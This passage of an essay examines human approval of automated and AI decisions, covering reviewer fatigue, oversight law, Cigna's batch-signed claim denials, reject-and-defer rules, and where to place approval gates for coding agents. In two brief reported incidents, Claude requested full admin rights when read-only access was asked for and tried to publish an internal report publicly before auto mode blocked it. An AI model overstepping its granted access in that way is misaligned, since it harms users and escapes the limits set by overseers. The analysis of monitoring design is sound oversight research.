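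That advantage depends on the assumed error rates. When Zhang and colleagues assumed that the full multiplication was half as mentally demanding, it met both their targets too. Splitting a review into pieces can also fail. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges found some of the invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable.

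Nobody has measured the bounds for human reviewers that the method needs. *h* has to hold for every check, including the last one of a long day, so an average from a short study wouldn't be enough. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that gives people the same claims and the same time in three conditions: checking the whole claim at once, checking small pieces from a fixed file, and checking small pieces they request from a model. The experiment would show whether smaller checks help and whether the conversation with the model helps further.

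## Should a person decide even when an automated check is more accurate?

Many people would want a judge to decide who goes to jail, or a manager to decide who loses a job, even if software made fewer mistakes. They may think the decision depends on values, that somebody should have to answer for it, or that the person it affects should be able to challenge it in front of another person. When people approve AI work only to catch errors, they could stop once an automated check catches more errors than they do. This may already be true of dangerous commands in Claude Code.

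### Decisions about values

COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use, predicts how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. Anyone can later check how accurate the predictions were for defendants who went free. But whether a 20% chance of arrest is high enough to hold a defendant in jail until his trial depends on how you weigh a possible crime against his freedom, his job and his children. If a program detains everyone above 20%, somebody chose that threshold, and more accurate predictions wouldn't show that it was a good choice.

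The best objection is that people can make this choice once and let software apply it to everyone. A legislature that sets a threshold in public is easier to hold to account than a hundred judges who each set their own. Individual discretion also has a poor record. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies in which judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

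This objection is convincing when people know in advance what should count, but less so when a case involves something the people who wrote the rule didn't think of, such as a defendant being the only carer for a dying parent. They could add an exception, but somebody first has to notice that the case needs one.

Even if a judge makes the decision, a risk score can change what she pays attention to. In experiments Green describes, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Recording her own view before she sees the score might help here too, since Green cites evidence that this can improve how people use algorithms.

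### Somebody to answer for it

A person who makes a decision can explain it, apologise for it, and lose her job or licence over it. The threat of punishment, which can't deter a program, gives her a reason to be careful. Anyone she harms also has somebody to hold responsible.

Whoever answers for a decision doesn't have to approve it. If a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer can be liable even though none of its employees approved that use of the brakes. A company could answer for its AI system in the same way. Adding an approver can even weaken accountability, because the company then has someone else to blame.

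In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who works with an automated system can take the blame for its failures because they were nearest, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Representatives of all three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, said that the investigation had failed, not the facial recognition. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

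The detective probably had more control than the operators Elish is most concerned about. If 24 of every 25 matches are wrong, a match is only a lead, and checking a lead before arresting someone is ordinary police work. But the chief and the vendors chose to give officers a tool that was nearly always wrong, and disciplining two officers doesn't address that choice.

### A decision people can challenge

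Suppose a screening program rejects a prospective tenant because it has confused him with someone who has the same name. Even if the program is right 99% of the time, he needs someone who will listen when he explains which fact is wrong and who can reverse the decision. He may also feel that he is owed a hearing whatever the outcome. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

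Appeals protect only the people who make them, which is their main weakness. According to PBS, US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 100,000. Green points out that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. He also expects human reviewers to do badly, because people who override algorithms usually make the results worse.

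That last point probably applies less to appeals than to routine approval. A reviewer who must approve each case mostly second-guesses the algorithm, while a reviewer who hears an appeal gets new evidence from the person who knows the case best.

A model could also review appeals, and it might handle a case of mistaken identity well. It would be less useful to a tenant who accepts the facts but thinks he deserves an exception, because someone with authority over the rule has to grant it.

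### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

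Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that would let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities responded with guidance that the person's involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related gap in December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know more about her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore can't rely on somebody at a bank formally having the last word. The judgment leaves open how much a lender must rely on a score to meet that test.

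Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a company can't pass off a token click as a human decision. Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. But the Act also lets companies automate more decisions. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, a company can generally automate it if it tells the person affected, lets them respond, and offers human intervention afterwards and a way to contest the result.

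The EU's AI Act concentrates on what the overseer can do. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, companies must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
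- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

None of this requires a person to approve each output, so a supervisor who can step in may be enough. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably some of the main uses. One of the two people can be the system's operator, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

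These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, they now start on 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

It is also unclear how anyone will test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that methods will range from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its users have heard of automation bias. But Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output, so only a trial could show whether users would press the button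 when they should.

### California's law on firing

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect in July 2027. The final text (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person has to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output.

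The reviewer may use personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses, but she may also use only the data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse's tracking software records too few parcels for one worker because his scanner is faulty. A reviewer who looks only at the same log will find that it supports firing him. An earlier draft would have required an independent investigation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Such an investigation would have been much more likely to uncover the fault.

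The employee gets a written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated its output. He can ask for a description of the data about him that the system used, and the notice must name someone he can contact for more information. But the Act doesn't give him a right to have that person reconsider the decision.

California's No Robo Bosses Act makes violations easier to prove. Once someone shows that an automated system contributed to a decision, the employer must show that it either didn't rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. Much will depend on the meaning of "primarily", which, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, the Act doesn't define. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although courts can order other remedies.

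The Act is also narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025. That bill covered independent contractors and nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

When the law requires a human decision, a company can end up providing only a signature. In many US states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

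The system, called PXDX, was much simpler than current AI. It checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for each test or procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor for denial. Doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor alone signed 121,000 in two months.

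Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. His own doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. A reviewer independent of Cigna then read his medical record and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it. Cigna eventually paid. The company had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would go unchallenged.

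Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. A former executive who helped conceive the system said Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

The first part of this reply may be true, because the same list can approve matching claims automatically. But Cigna's internal documents show that it also used the list to stop paying claims it had been paying. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and then added it. A denial after treatment leaves the patient with the bill, even though it doesn't take the treatment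 away.

Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, so the case doesn't show that the list was inaccurate. But the doctors' signatures couldn't have made it more accurate, because the doctors didn't see any information that might have changed their minds. Openly automatic denials would have been just as accurate, and patients would have known that no doctor had looked at their claims.

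According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members brought a class action in California, alleging that the company had failed to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for internal documents in May 2023, and that several state and federal regulators were also looking into the system.

### Do these rules make bad systems look safe?

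Green argues that requirements for human oversight tend to fail because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. He examined 41 laws, policies and other documents about how governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that people must be free to use their own discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches.

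His more original claim is that the rules do harm as well as failing to help. Adding a person lets an agency adopt a doubtful algorithm that it wouldn't dare let decide on its own, and gives the agency an answer to critics. Austria's employment service, for example, praised an algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but when people raised concerns, it described the algorithm as just a "second opinion".

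Green's clearest legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it is allowed only when it makes no difference.

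Green doesn't want to remove the people and let the algorithms run alone. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, he would ban however accurate the technology becomes. For the rest, he would assign roles according to how far anyone has shown the algorithm to be reliable and how much discretion the decision needs:

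| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | Mainly people decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would first have to show by experiment that they perform better together, starting with laypeople and then testing the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this approval step on a law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

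Green judges the existing rules mainly by whether people correct errors. That is a reasonable test, because governments present human oversight as protection against mistakes and bias. A defender of the rules could fairly reply that a person may be there to answer for the decision or to hear an appeal. But someone who approves decisions without checking them is unlikely to handle appeals any better.

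The evidence is mixed. Green himself cites a study in which staff overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Such exceptions support his proposal to test each arrangement, and they make it harder to assume that every one will fail.

His alternative could also turn into a formality. Councillors given a long technical report may have no more time or expertise than an overworked official. But they would have one system to examine instead of thousands of cases a month, and opponents could read the same report and point out its flaws. The bigger limitation is that a company like Cigna has no council to ask. A regulator would have to require the evidence instead, and could start by asking what a doctor sees before signing.

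### When a decision is really a person's own

A decision is a person's own only if she has enough time to consider the case, the competence to judge it, information that could change her mind, and the authority to refuse. Cigna's doctors presumably had the competence, but they had almost no time and, according to the former employees, no patient records.

A company can easily work out whether it has allowed enough time. If reviewing a claim properly takes five minutes, 300,000 claims take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for two months. A company that employs far fewer knows before it starts that doctors won't really make most of the decisions.

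A reviewer needs information beyond the system's output, and preferably beyond the data behind it. The warehouse reviewer needs to hear from the worker about his scanner, and the decision in van Terheyden's case changed after someone finally read his medical record.

A reviewer's authority is harder to judge from outside, because nearly every reviewer is formally allowed to refuse. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. A doctor who stopped to open files would have fallen behind on it, even if her contract allowed her to take that time.

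Some European guidance treats a reviewer's near-constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that. If an employer responds by expecting a certain number of overrides, a careful reviewer may overturn correct decisions.

Meeting all four conditions lets a person weigh values, answer for the result or hear an appeal, though it doesn't make her more accurate than the software. If she lacks any of the four, she can't do these things properly. An employer can test for all four by planting errors, as long as it also checks whether her refusals to approve outputs are upheld.

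## Where should a person's approval be placed?

A review is worth doing if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. With *p*, *c* and *b* as before, let *L* be the loss that a bad output causes, *t* the cost of the reviewer's time, and *k* the cost of blocking a good output by mistake. The average value of one review is

p × L × c − t − (1 − p) × b × k

Suppose 0.5% of an agent's actions are bad, a bad one costs $10,000, and a review takes $8 of somebody's time (six minutes at $80 an hour). These inputs are only illustrative, and false blocks cost nothing for now. With no checking at all, the average loss is $50 per action, and a reviewer prevents whatever share of it she catches:

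| Who reviews, and when | Loss prevented per review | Value after $8 of time |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, no automated check | $30 | $22 |
| Catches 13.6%, no automated check | $6.80 | −$1.20 |
| Catches 60%, after a check that stops 89% | about $3.30 | about −$4.70 |
| The same, but a bad action costs $1 million | about $330 | about $322 |

The 13.6% is the testers' catch rate in Anthropic's study, and the 89% is the classifier's.

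False blocks can matter too. If blocking a good action costs $50 in delay, a reviewer who blocks 2% of good actions costs about $1 per review. One who blocks 20% costs about $10, nearly half of the $22 in the top row.

Nobody knows *p* or *L* exactly, but knowing which side of the break-even point you are on is often enough. At a $10,000 loss, the reviewer who catches 60% of bad actions is worth the $8 she costs per action if more than about one action in 750 is bad. A team that doesn't know whether its rate of bad actions is nearer one in 100 or one in 10,000 should find out before debating approval prompts.

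The formula can understate the cost of quick approvals because it leaves out the attention each prompt uses up. Five seconds on a permission prompt costs about 11 cents at the same wage, so the prompt would seem worthwhile even at the testers' catch rate. But in Turan's model of a tiring reviewer, adding one harmless action early in a long queue takes away the equivalent of 0.8 fully reliable reviews from the later actions. If each of those actions carries an average loss of $50, the extra prompt costs $40. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so the $40 is only an example, but a prompt's cost may come mostly from lost attention and very little from wages.

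### Why you can't just multiply two catch rates

The $3.30 in the table is based on the reviewer catching 60% of the bad actions that the automated check missed. That rate is probably too optimistic, because bad actions that get past a good check tend to look harmless.

In the tester study, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. At their usual rate of 13.6%, the testers would have stopped about 16 of those, but they stopped only 6, or about 5%. Together, the classifier and the testers stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Six is a small number, so the testers' true rate on the missed commands could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but that whole range is below 13.6%.

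If the 60% reviewer's catch rate fell in the same proportion, she would catch about 23% of what the check missed. She would then prevent about $1.25 of loss per review instead of $3.30, or about $125 instead of $330 where $1 million is at stake. In practice she might do even worse, because the testers were answering permission prompts, not rechecking commands they knew a classifier had passed, and people tend to look less carefully after an automated check.

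To measure how much a reviewer adds to its automated check, a company can plant faults, keep only the ones the check misses, and see how many of those she catches. Her catch rate on all faults doesn't measure this, because it includes faults the check would have caught without her.

A reviewer adds more when she has information the automated check lacks, such as which branches she meant when she told an agent to clean up old ones. It makes more sense to ask her about that than to ask whether the command looks dangerous, which the check has already assessed.

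### When a program should decline to decide

Engineers worked out decades ago when a program should pass a case on, or "reject" it, instead of deciding it. Chow (1957), who was designing machines to read printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest average loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting a case, now called Chow's rule.

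Let a wrong answer cost 1 and passing the case on cost *r*. If the program is 90% sure of its answer, answering has an average cost of 0.1, so it should answer only if *r* is more than 0.1. For a yes-or-no question where *q* is the probability that the answer is yes, the program should:

- answer yes if q is above 1 − r
- answer no if q is below r
- pass the case on if q is in between.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses r = 0.2 as an example. The program then answers yes whenever *q* is above 80%, whether *q* is 88% or 96%.

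*r* is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, both in dollars. If a review costs $8 and an error costs $40, *r* is 0.2. If an error costs $10,000, *r* is 0.0008, and the program's confidence must be at least 99.92% for it to answer without review.

The main problem with the rule is that few programs can estimate their confidence that precisely. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people usually don't have in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Separate thresholds won't help much with a language model that is confidently wrong, because it never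 passes the case to a person.

Turan's guard for coding agents had a similar problem. Turan treated running an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as a needless escalation. With that ratio, an action should run without review only if there is less than a 2% chance that it should be blocked. On 125 deliberately hard actions, the guard's risk scores weren't good enough for this, and it had to escalate nearly all the safe actions to avoid missing any dangerous ones. A lower ratio would have allowed more actions to run without review, so whoever sets the ratio largely decides how often a person has to review an action.

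Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to passing a case to a person, and it accounts for her accuracy only if someone includes her expected errors in that cost. Suppose a review takes $8 of her time, she gets 5% of these decisions wrong, and each mistake costs $10,000. Passing her a case then costs $508 on average, so the program needs to be only about 95% sure to answer alone, rather than the 99.92% required when only her time is counted.

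### Deferring to someone who is better at the case

Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with an estimate of how well a particular person would do on a particular case. The program passes a case to the person if the person is at least as likely as the program to be right.

This can reverse the decision. Suppose the program's confidence is 70% on a case where the person would be right 60% of the time. With r = 0.2, Chow's rule sends the case to her, while learning to defer leaves it with the program. If the program's confidence is instead 90% and she would be right 97% of the time, Chow's rule leaves the case with the program and learning to defer sends it to her.

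*Predict Responsibly* (2017), one of the original papers on learning to defer, compared the method with plain rejection and found it more accurate at every rate of deferral, because the model had adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train such a system from samples of an expert's decisions. The system has a classifier and a rejector, which assigns each case to either the classifier or the expert. Training aims to reduce the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the rest.

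The usual version assumes that the person is equally reliable on a given kind of case throughout the day. It also requires a record of her decisions on cases where somebody later established the right answer. A fraud team may have such a record, but most code reviewers don't. The person in these models gives her own answer, while somebody at an approval gate has usually seen the AI's answer first and may follow it.

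### Deferring when people have limited time

If one expert is better than the program and all her colleagues, ordinary learning to defer sends her every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system designed to avoid this. One model estimates the right answer to each case, and another predicts how likely each expert is to get it right. A solver then assigns the cases to minimize the total expected loss from errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

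Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of these cases:

| Case | Program is right | She is right | Cost of an error | Expected saving if she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 62% | $10,000 | $200 |
| B | 90% | 98% | $10,000 | $800 |
| C | 95% | 97% | $100,000 | $2,000 |

She should take case C, even though the program's confidence is highest for that case. Sending her the case with the lowest confidence would save a tenth as much.

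Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, and it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. DeCCaF needs only one expert's decision on each past case, and a manager can change the limits from day to day without retraining it. Alves and colleagues also warn against training the classifier and the rejector together. Doing so makes the classifier worse at the cases that would likely go to an expert, which is a problem when the expert is unavailable.

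DeCCaF limits how many cases a person gets, but assumes her accuracy stays constant within that limit. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, models her accuracy as rising during a short warm-up and then declining as she handles more cases. In one of their example curves, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. After the warm-up, each case she handles makes her slightly worse at later ones, so FALCON has to plan the whole session instead of judging each case separately. It may be better not to send her an easy case early on, so that she is more accurate on later ones.

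FALCON generally did better than methods that ignore fatigue, on four sets of images and at every split of work between person and program. But the people in these tests were simulated, and their fatigue followed the fatigue curves exactly. The model assumes that a reviewer tires only from the cases she handles, doesn't recover during a session, and starts the next one fresh. A real reviewer may arrive tired from a meeting or recover over lunch.

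*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses the person's recent record instead of an assumed curve. It cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the person got recent cases right and sends that person fewer cases when their results get worse. It did better than ordinary learning to defer in three sets of tests. The experts were again simulated, although some of them followed accuracy curves taken from real people.

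This requires somebody to find out fairly quickly whether the reviewer was right. In code review, the answer may come months later or never. Planted errors could provide quicker feedback, but two or three a day would be too few to show whether her attention had slipped.

A team can use these ideas without building any of the systems. It can cap the number of escalations per person per day, rank cases by the expected benefit of a review instead of by the program's uncertainty, and put the highest-stakes decisions early in a session. Turan suggests future work on a guard that escalates cases based on that expected benefit, given the reviewer's remaining attention.

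### Reasons to ask a person

A team deciding which actions to escalate rarely has good probabilities, but it usually knows four useful things about an action.

Approval is more useful when an action can't be undone. A file under version control can be restored within minutes if an agent overwrites it, but an email to every customer can't be unsent. Before adding an approval, a team should check whether it can limit the damage. Huang and Zhou describe nested limits on what a single action can do, from restricted file and network access to spending caps. In the earlier example, a cap that cuts the worst loss from $10,000 to $1,000 also cuts the 60% reviewer's saving from $30 to $3, which is less than the $8 her review costs. The cap also applies at weekends, when she may not be working.

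**How soon would the harm show?** Suppose an agent enters a wrong price that loses $5 on each of 100 orders a day. The company loses $500 if somebody notices the next day, but $45,000 if nobody notices for 90 days, and correcting the price doesn't recover the money. A long delay is therefore a reason to check more beforehand, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the reviewer is any good, because she rarely learns which of her approvals were mistakes.

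**Is this kind of work new?** When an agent first touches the payment system, or a new model replaces the old one, an automated check may not catch errors at the rate measured before. A person should then review the outputs, but a reviewer may not know the new area either, so the work should go to someone who does. Once a team has checked 300 outputs of the new kind and found nothing wrong, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are bad, and can review less.

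**Is it clear what the user wants?** An unclear request is the strongest of the four reasons to ask the user, because she can usually clarify it in a few seconds. In the branch example, suppose there is a 30% chance she didn't mean to include the shared branches, and restoring them would cost $100. Asking her saves about $30 on average and uses a few cents' worth of her time. The question should be specific, such as "Delete the branches on the shared server too?" If the agent only shows her a command and an "approve" button, she has to notice the ambiguity herself.

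People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. As the "pragmatic" reviewer, it labeled 87 safe, and as the "cautious" one, only 45. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did, but if a team hasn't written down how much risk it will tolerate, the outcome of an escalation may depend on who reviews it.

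### Reading a sample

If 1% of outputs are bad, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At $8 per review, a company that produces 30,000 outputs a month would pay $2,400 to check 300 of them, compared with $240,000 to check them all.

Those 300 checks help find patterns. If an agent always mishandles refunds in foreign currencies, one example may be enough for somebody to fix the instructions for all later refunds. But the sample catches few individual errors, and about 297 of the month's 300 bad outputs go out unread. If a single output would cause a disaster, there is a 99% chance that it isn't in the sample. Sampling is therefore a poor substitute for a gate on anything that can do great damage at once.

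The 95% figure also holds only if the reviewer recognises every bad output she reads. If she catches 60% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 84%, and she needs about 500 checks to get back to 95%. If she catches 13.6%, she needs about 2,200. Sampled reviews should therefore be slow and careful. This is easier to arrange for sampled reviews than for approvals because nobody is waiting for the answer.

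Rare mistakes need far bigger samples. If a check stops 89% of bad outputs, the 0.5% rate of bad outputs in the first example falls to about 0.055%, and a reviewer would have to read about 5,400 passed outputs for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. A team can learn what such a check misses with less effort by planting faults. Blocked outputs are also worth sampling to measure the false-block rate.

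A team can combine the two approaches by reviewing every change to the payment code and a random 1% of everything else. The sample no longer represents the rest if reviewers choose what looks interesting, or if the people who submit work know which pieces somebody will read.

### Plan, specification, action or release

A person can approve an agent's work at several points, and she knows different things at each.

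When a person approves a **plan**, she judges whether it describes the work she wants, which she usually knows better than any automated check. Most disagreement may also occur at this stage, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. Suppose 20% of plans head in the wrong direction, each wasting $200 of work, and she catches 60% of them. Each review then saves $24 on average, even when nothing dangerous is involved. However, the agent can still depart from the approved plan or carry it out badly. Software can catch some departures, for example by flagging edits to files not listed in the plan.

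A **specification** outlasts the plan because it describes what the result has to do, not how the agent should do it. An hour spent on a good one costs $80, or 40 cents per change if the team uses it to check 200 later changes. Approving it is also the only chance to notice that a result could meet the specification and still be the wrong thing to build. However, people are bad at spotting missing requirements, so they may approve an incomplete specification.

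Approving a **single action** is the last chance to stop something irreversible. People have also done worst at this kind of approval, because they repeatedly see commands without seeing their effects. This is a reason to keep the approval but use it rarely, such as for changes to live systems, payments, and messages to people outside the company. Some tools let the person do more than accept or refuse. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can hand control back so that the person can change the details of an action before it runs.

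At **release**, the work is finished, so the approver can look at test results instead of a promise. But people have already spent money and made plans, which makes it harder for her to refuse. She also has to rely on whoever chose the tests. Her approval adds very little if the same agent wrote the program, chose the tests and summarised the results.

Some companies already have people approve finished work instead of each action. Anthropic reports that Adobe's agents build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in auto mode, and that engineers review the finished pull requests. Nuro's research agents work overnight and leave pull requests to review in the morning. In late October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, so many users outside programming will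 stop approving each action too.

Anthropic's examples suggest which actions need a person. In one, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The request was clear, so a classifier could spot the mismatch without a person's help. In another, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked that and asked the user what to do next. The block needed no human judgement, but only the user could say where the report should go.

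### Approving what has to be demonstrated

Sion and April propose a document, the Verification Contract, that a person approves instead of reading the code. Unlike a specification, which describes what the system must do, the contract sets out what somebody must demonstrate before the company accepts the system. For each requirement, it lists guarantees (claims that a test could prove false) and the evidence each one needs. The person approves the contract before any code exists, so the builder can't adjust the claims to fit what it has built.

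One of their examples is that retrying a payment must never create a second transaction. If a customer presses "pay", the connection times out, and her browser sends the request again, she should be charged only once. A team might turn this into a guarantee that two requests with the same label from the same user produce one transaction, and ask for tests that interrupt the first request at different moments.

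The person has something to decide at three stages:

1. **Before the work starts**, she decides whether the requirement is right. A customer may really want to buy the same ticket twice within a minute, so somebody has to say how the system should tell a retry from a second purchase. An agent can draft the contract, but it has to list such ambiguities as open questions and not settle them itself.
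2. **During the work**, she can look at counterexamples. If the builder argues that a failed test demands something the specification doesn't require, she can decide who is right.
3. **At release**, she reads a report. In Sion and April's example, it recommends blocking the change, because a payment that timed out and was retried left two transactions in the database. Once the builder has fixed this, she still has to decide about the untested case of several servers retrying at once. She might accept the risk, release to a few customers first, or wait for a better test.

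She doesn't need to read code for any of this, and the contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the size of the program. The amount of evidence required can also vary. A rule about who may read private documents might require tests that catch every fault deliberately planted in the access checks, while a tool that formats text might need only a few worked examples.

The contract is still a proposal, and Sion and April wrote the example to illustrate it. In their experiment, the verifiers worked directly from specifications, and nobody produced a contract or a release report. Sion and April say a user study is needed to find out whether such a report helps people make better decisions than ordinary test results do.

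Sion and April's experiment does support one part of the idea. When a fresh model read the specification before seeing any code, it raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. But no model asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which is the open question in their own sample contract. So a person who approves a contract should read it and look for what is missing. If she approves it without reading it, every later check will rest on a document that nobody has thought about.

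### Choosing where to put the approval

A team can start by reducing the damage an error could do, then add the best automated check it can get, and only then work out what a person would add. That calculation doesn't apply where the law requires a human decision or the choice is about values. Where more than one row of the table fits, the team should follow the most cautious one.

| Situation | What the software does | What the person does |
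|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, and harm shows quickly | Lets the action run and records it | Reads a random sample |
| Easy to undo, but harm shows late | Runs the check and keeps old versions for longer | Reads a larger sample and goes back to older outputs |
| Hard to undo, with a check measured on this kind of work | Blocks anything that fails | Approves the specification and the risks left untested, and approves single actions only if the remaining loss justifies it |
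| Hard to undo, with no reliable check | Limits the damage with backups, caps or a trial run | Approves each action, with few per day and knowledge of the subject |
| Unclear what the user wants | Stops and asks a specific question | Answers it |
| New kind of work, or a new model | Runs the check but treats its catch rate as unknown | Reviews everything at first, then a sample |
| Never acceptable, such as sending passwords to an outsider | Blocks it and offers no "approve" button | Changes the rule, if it is wrong, outside the task |
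| A choice about values, or one the law reserves for people | Checks the facts | Decides, with enough time, information and authority to refuse |
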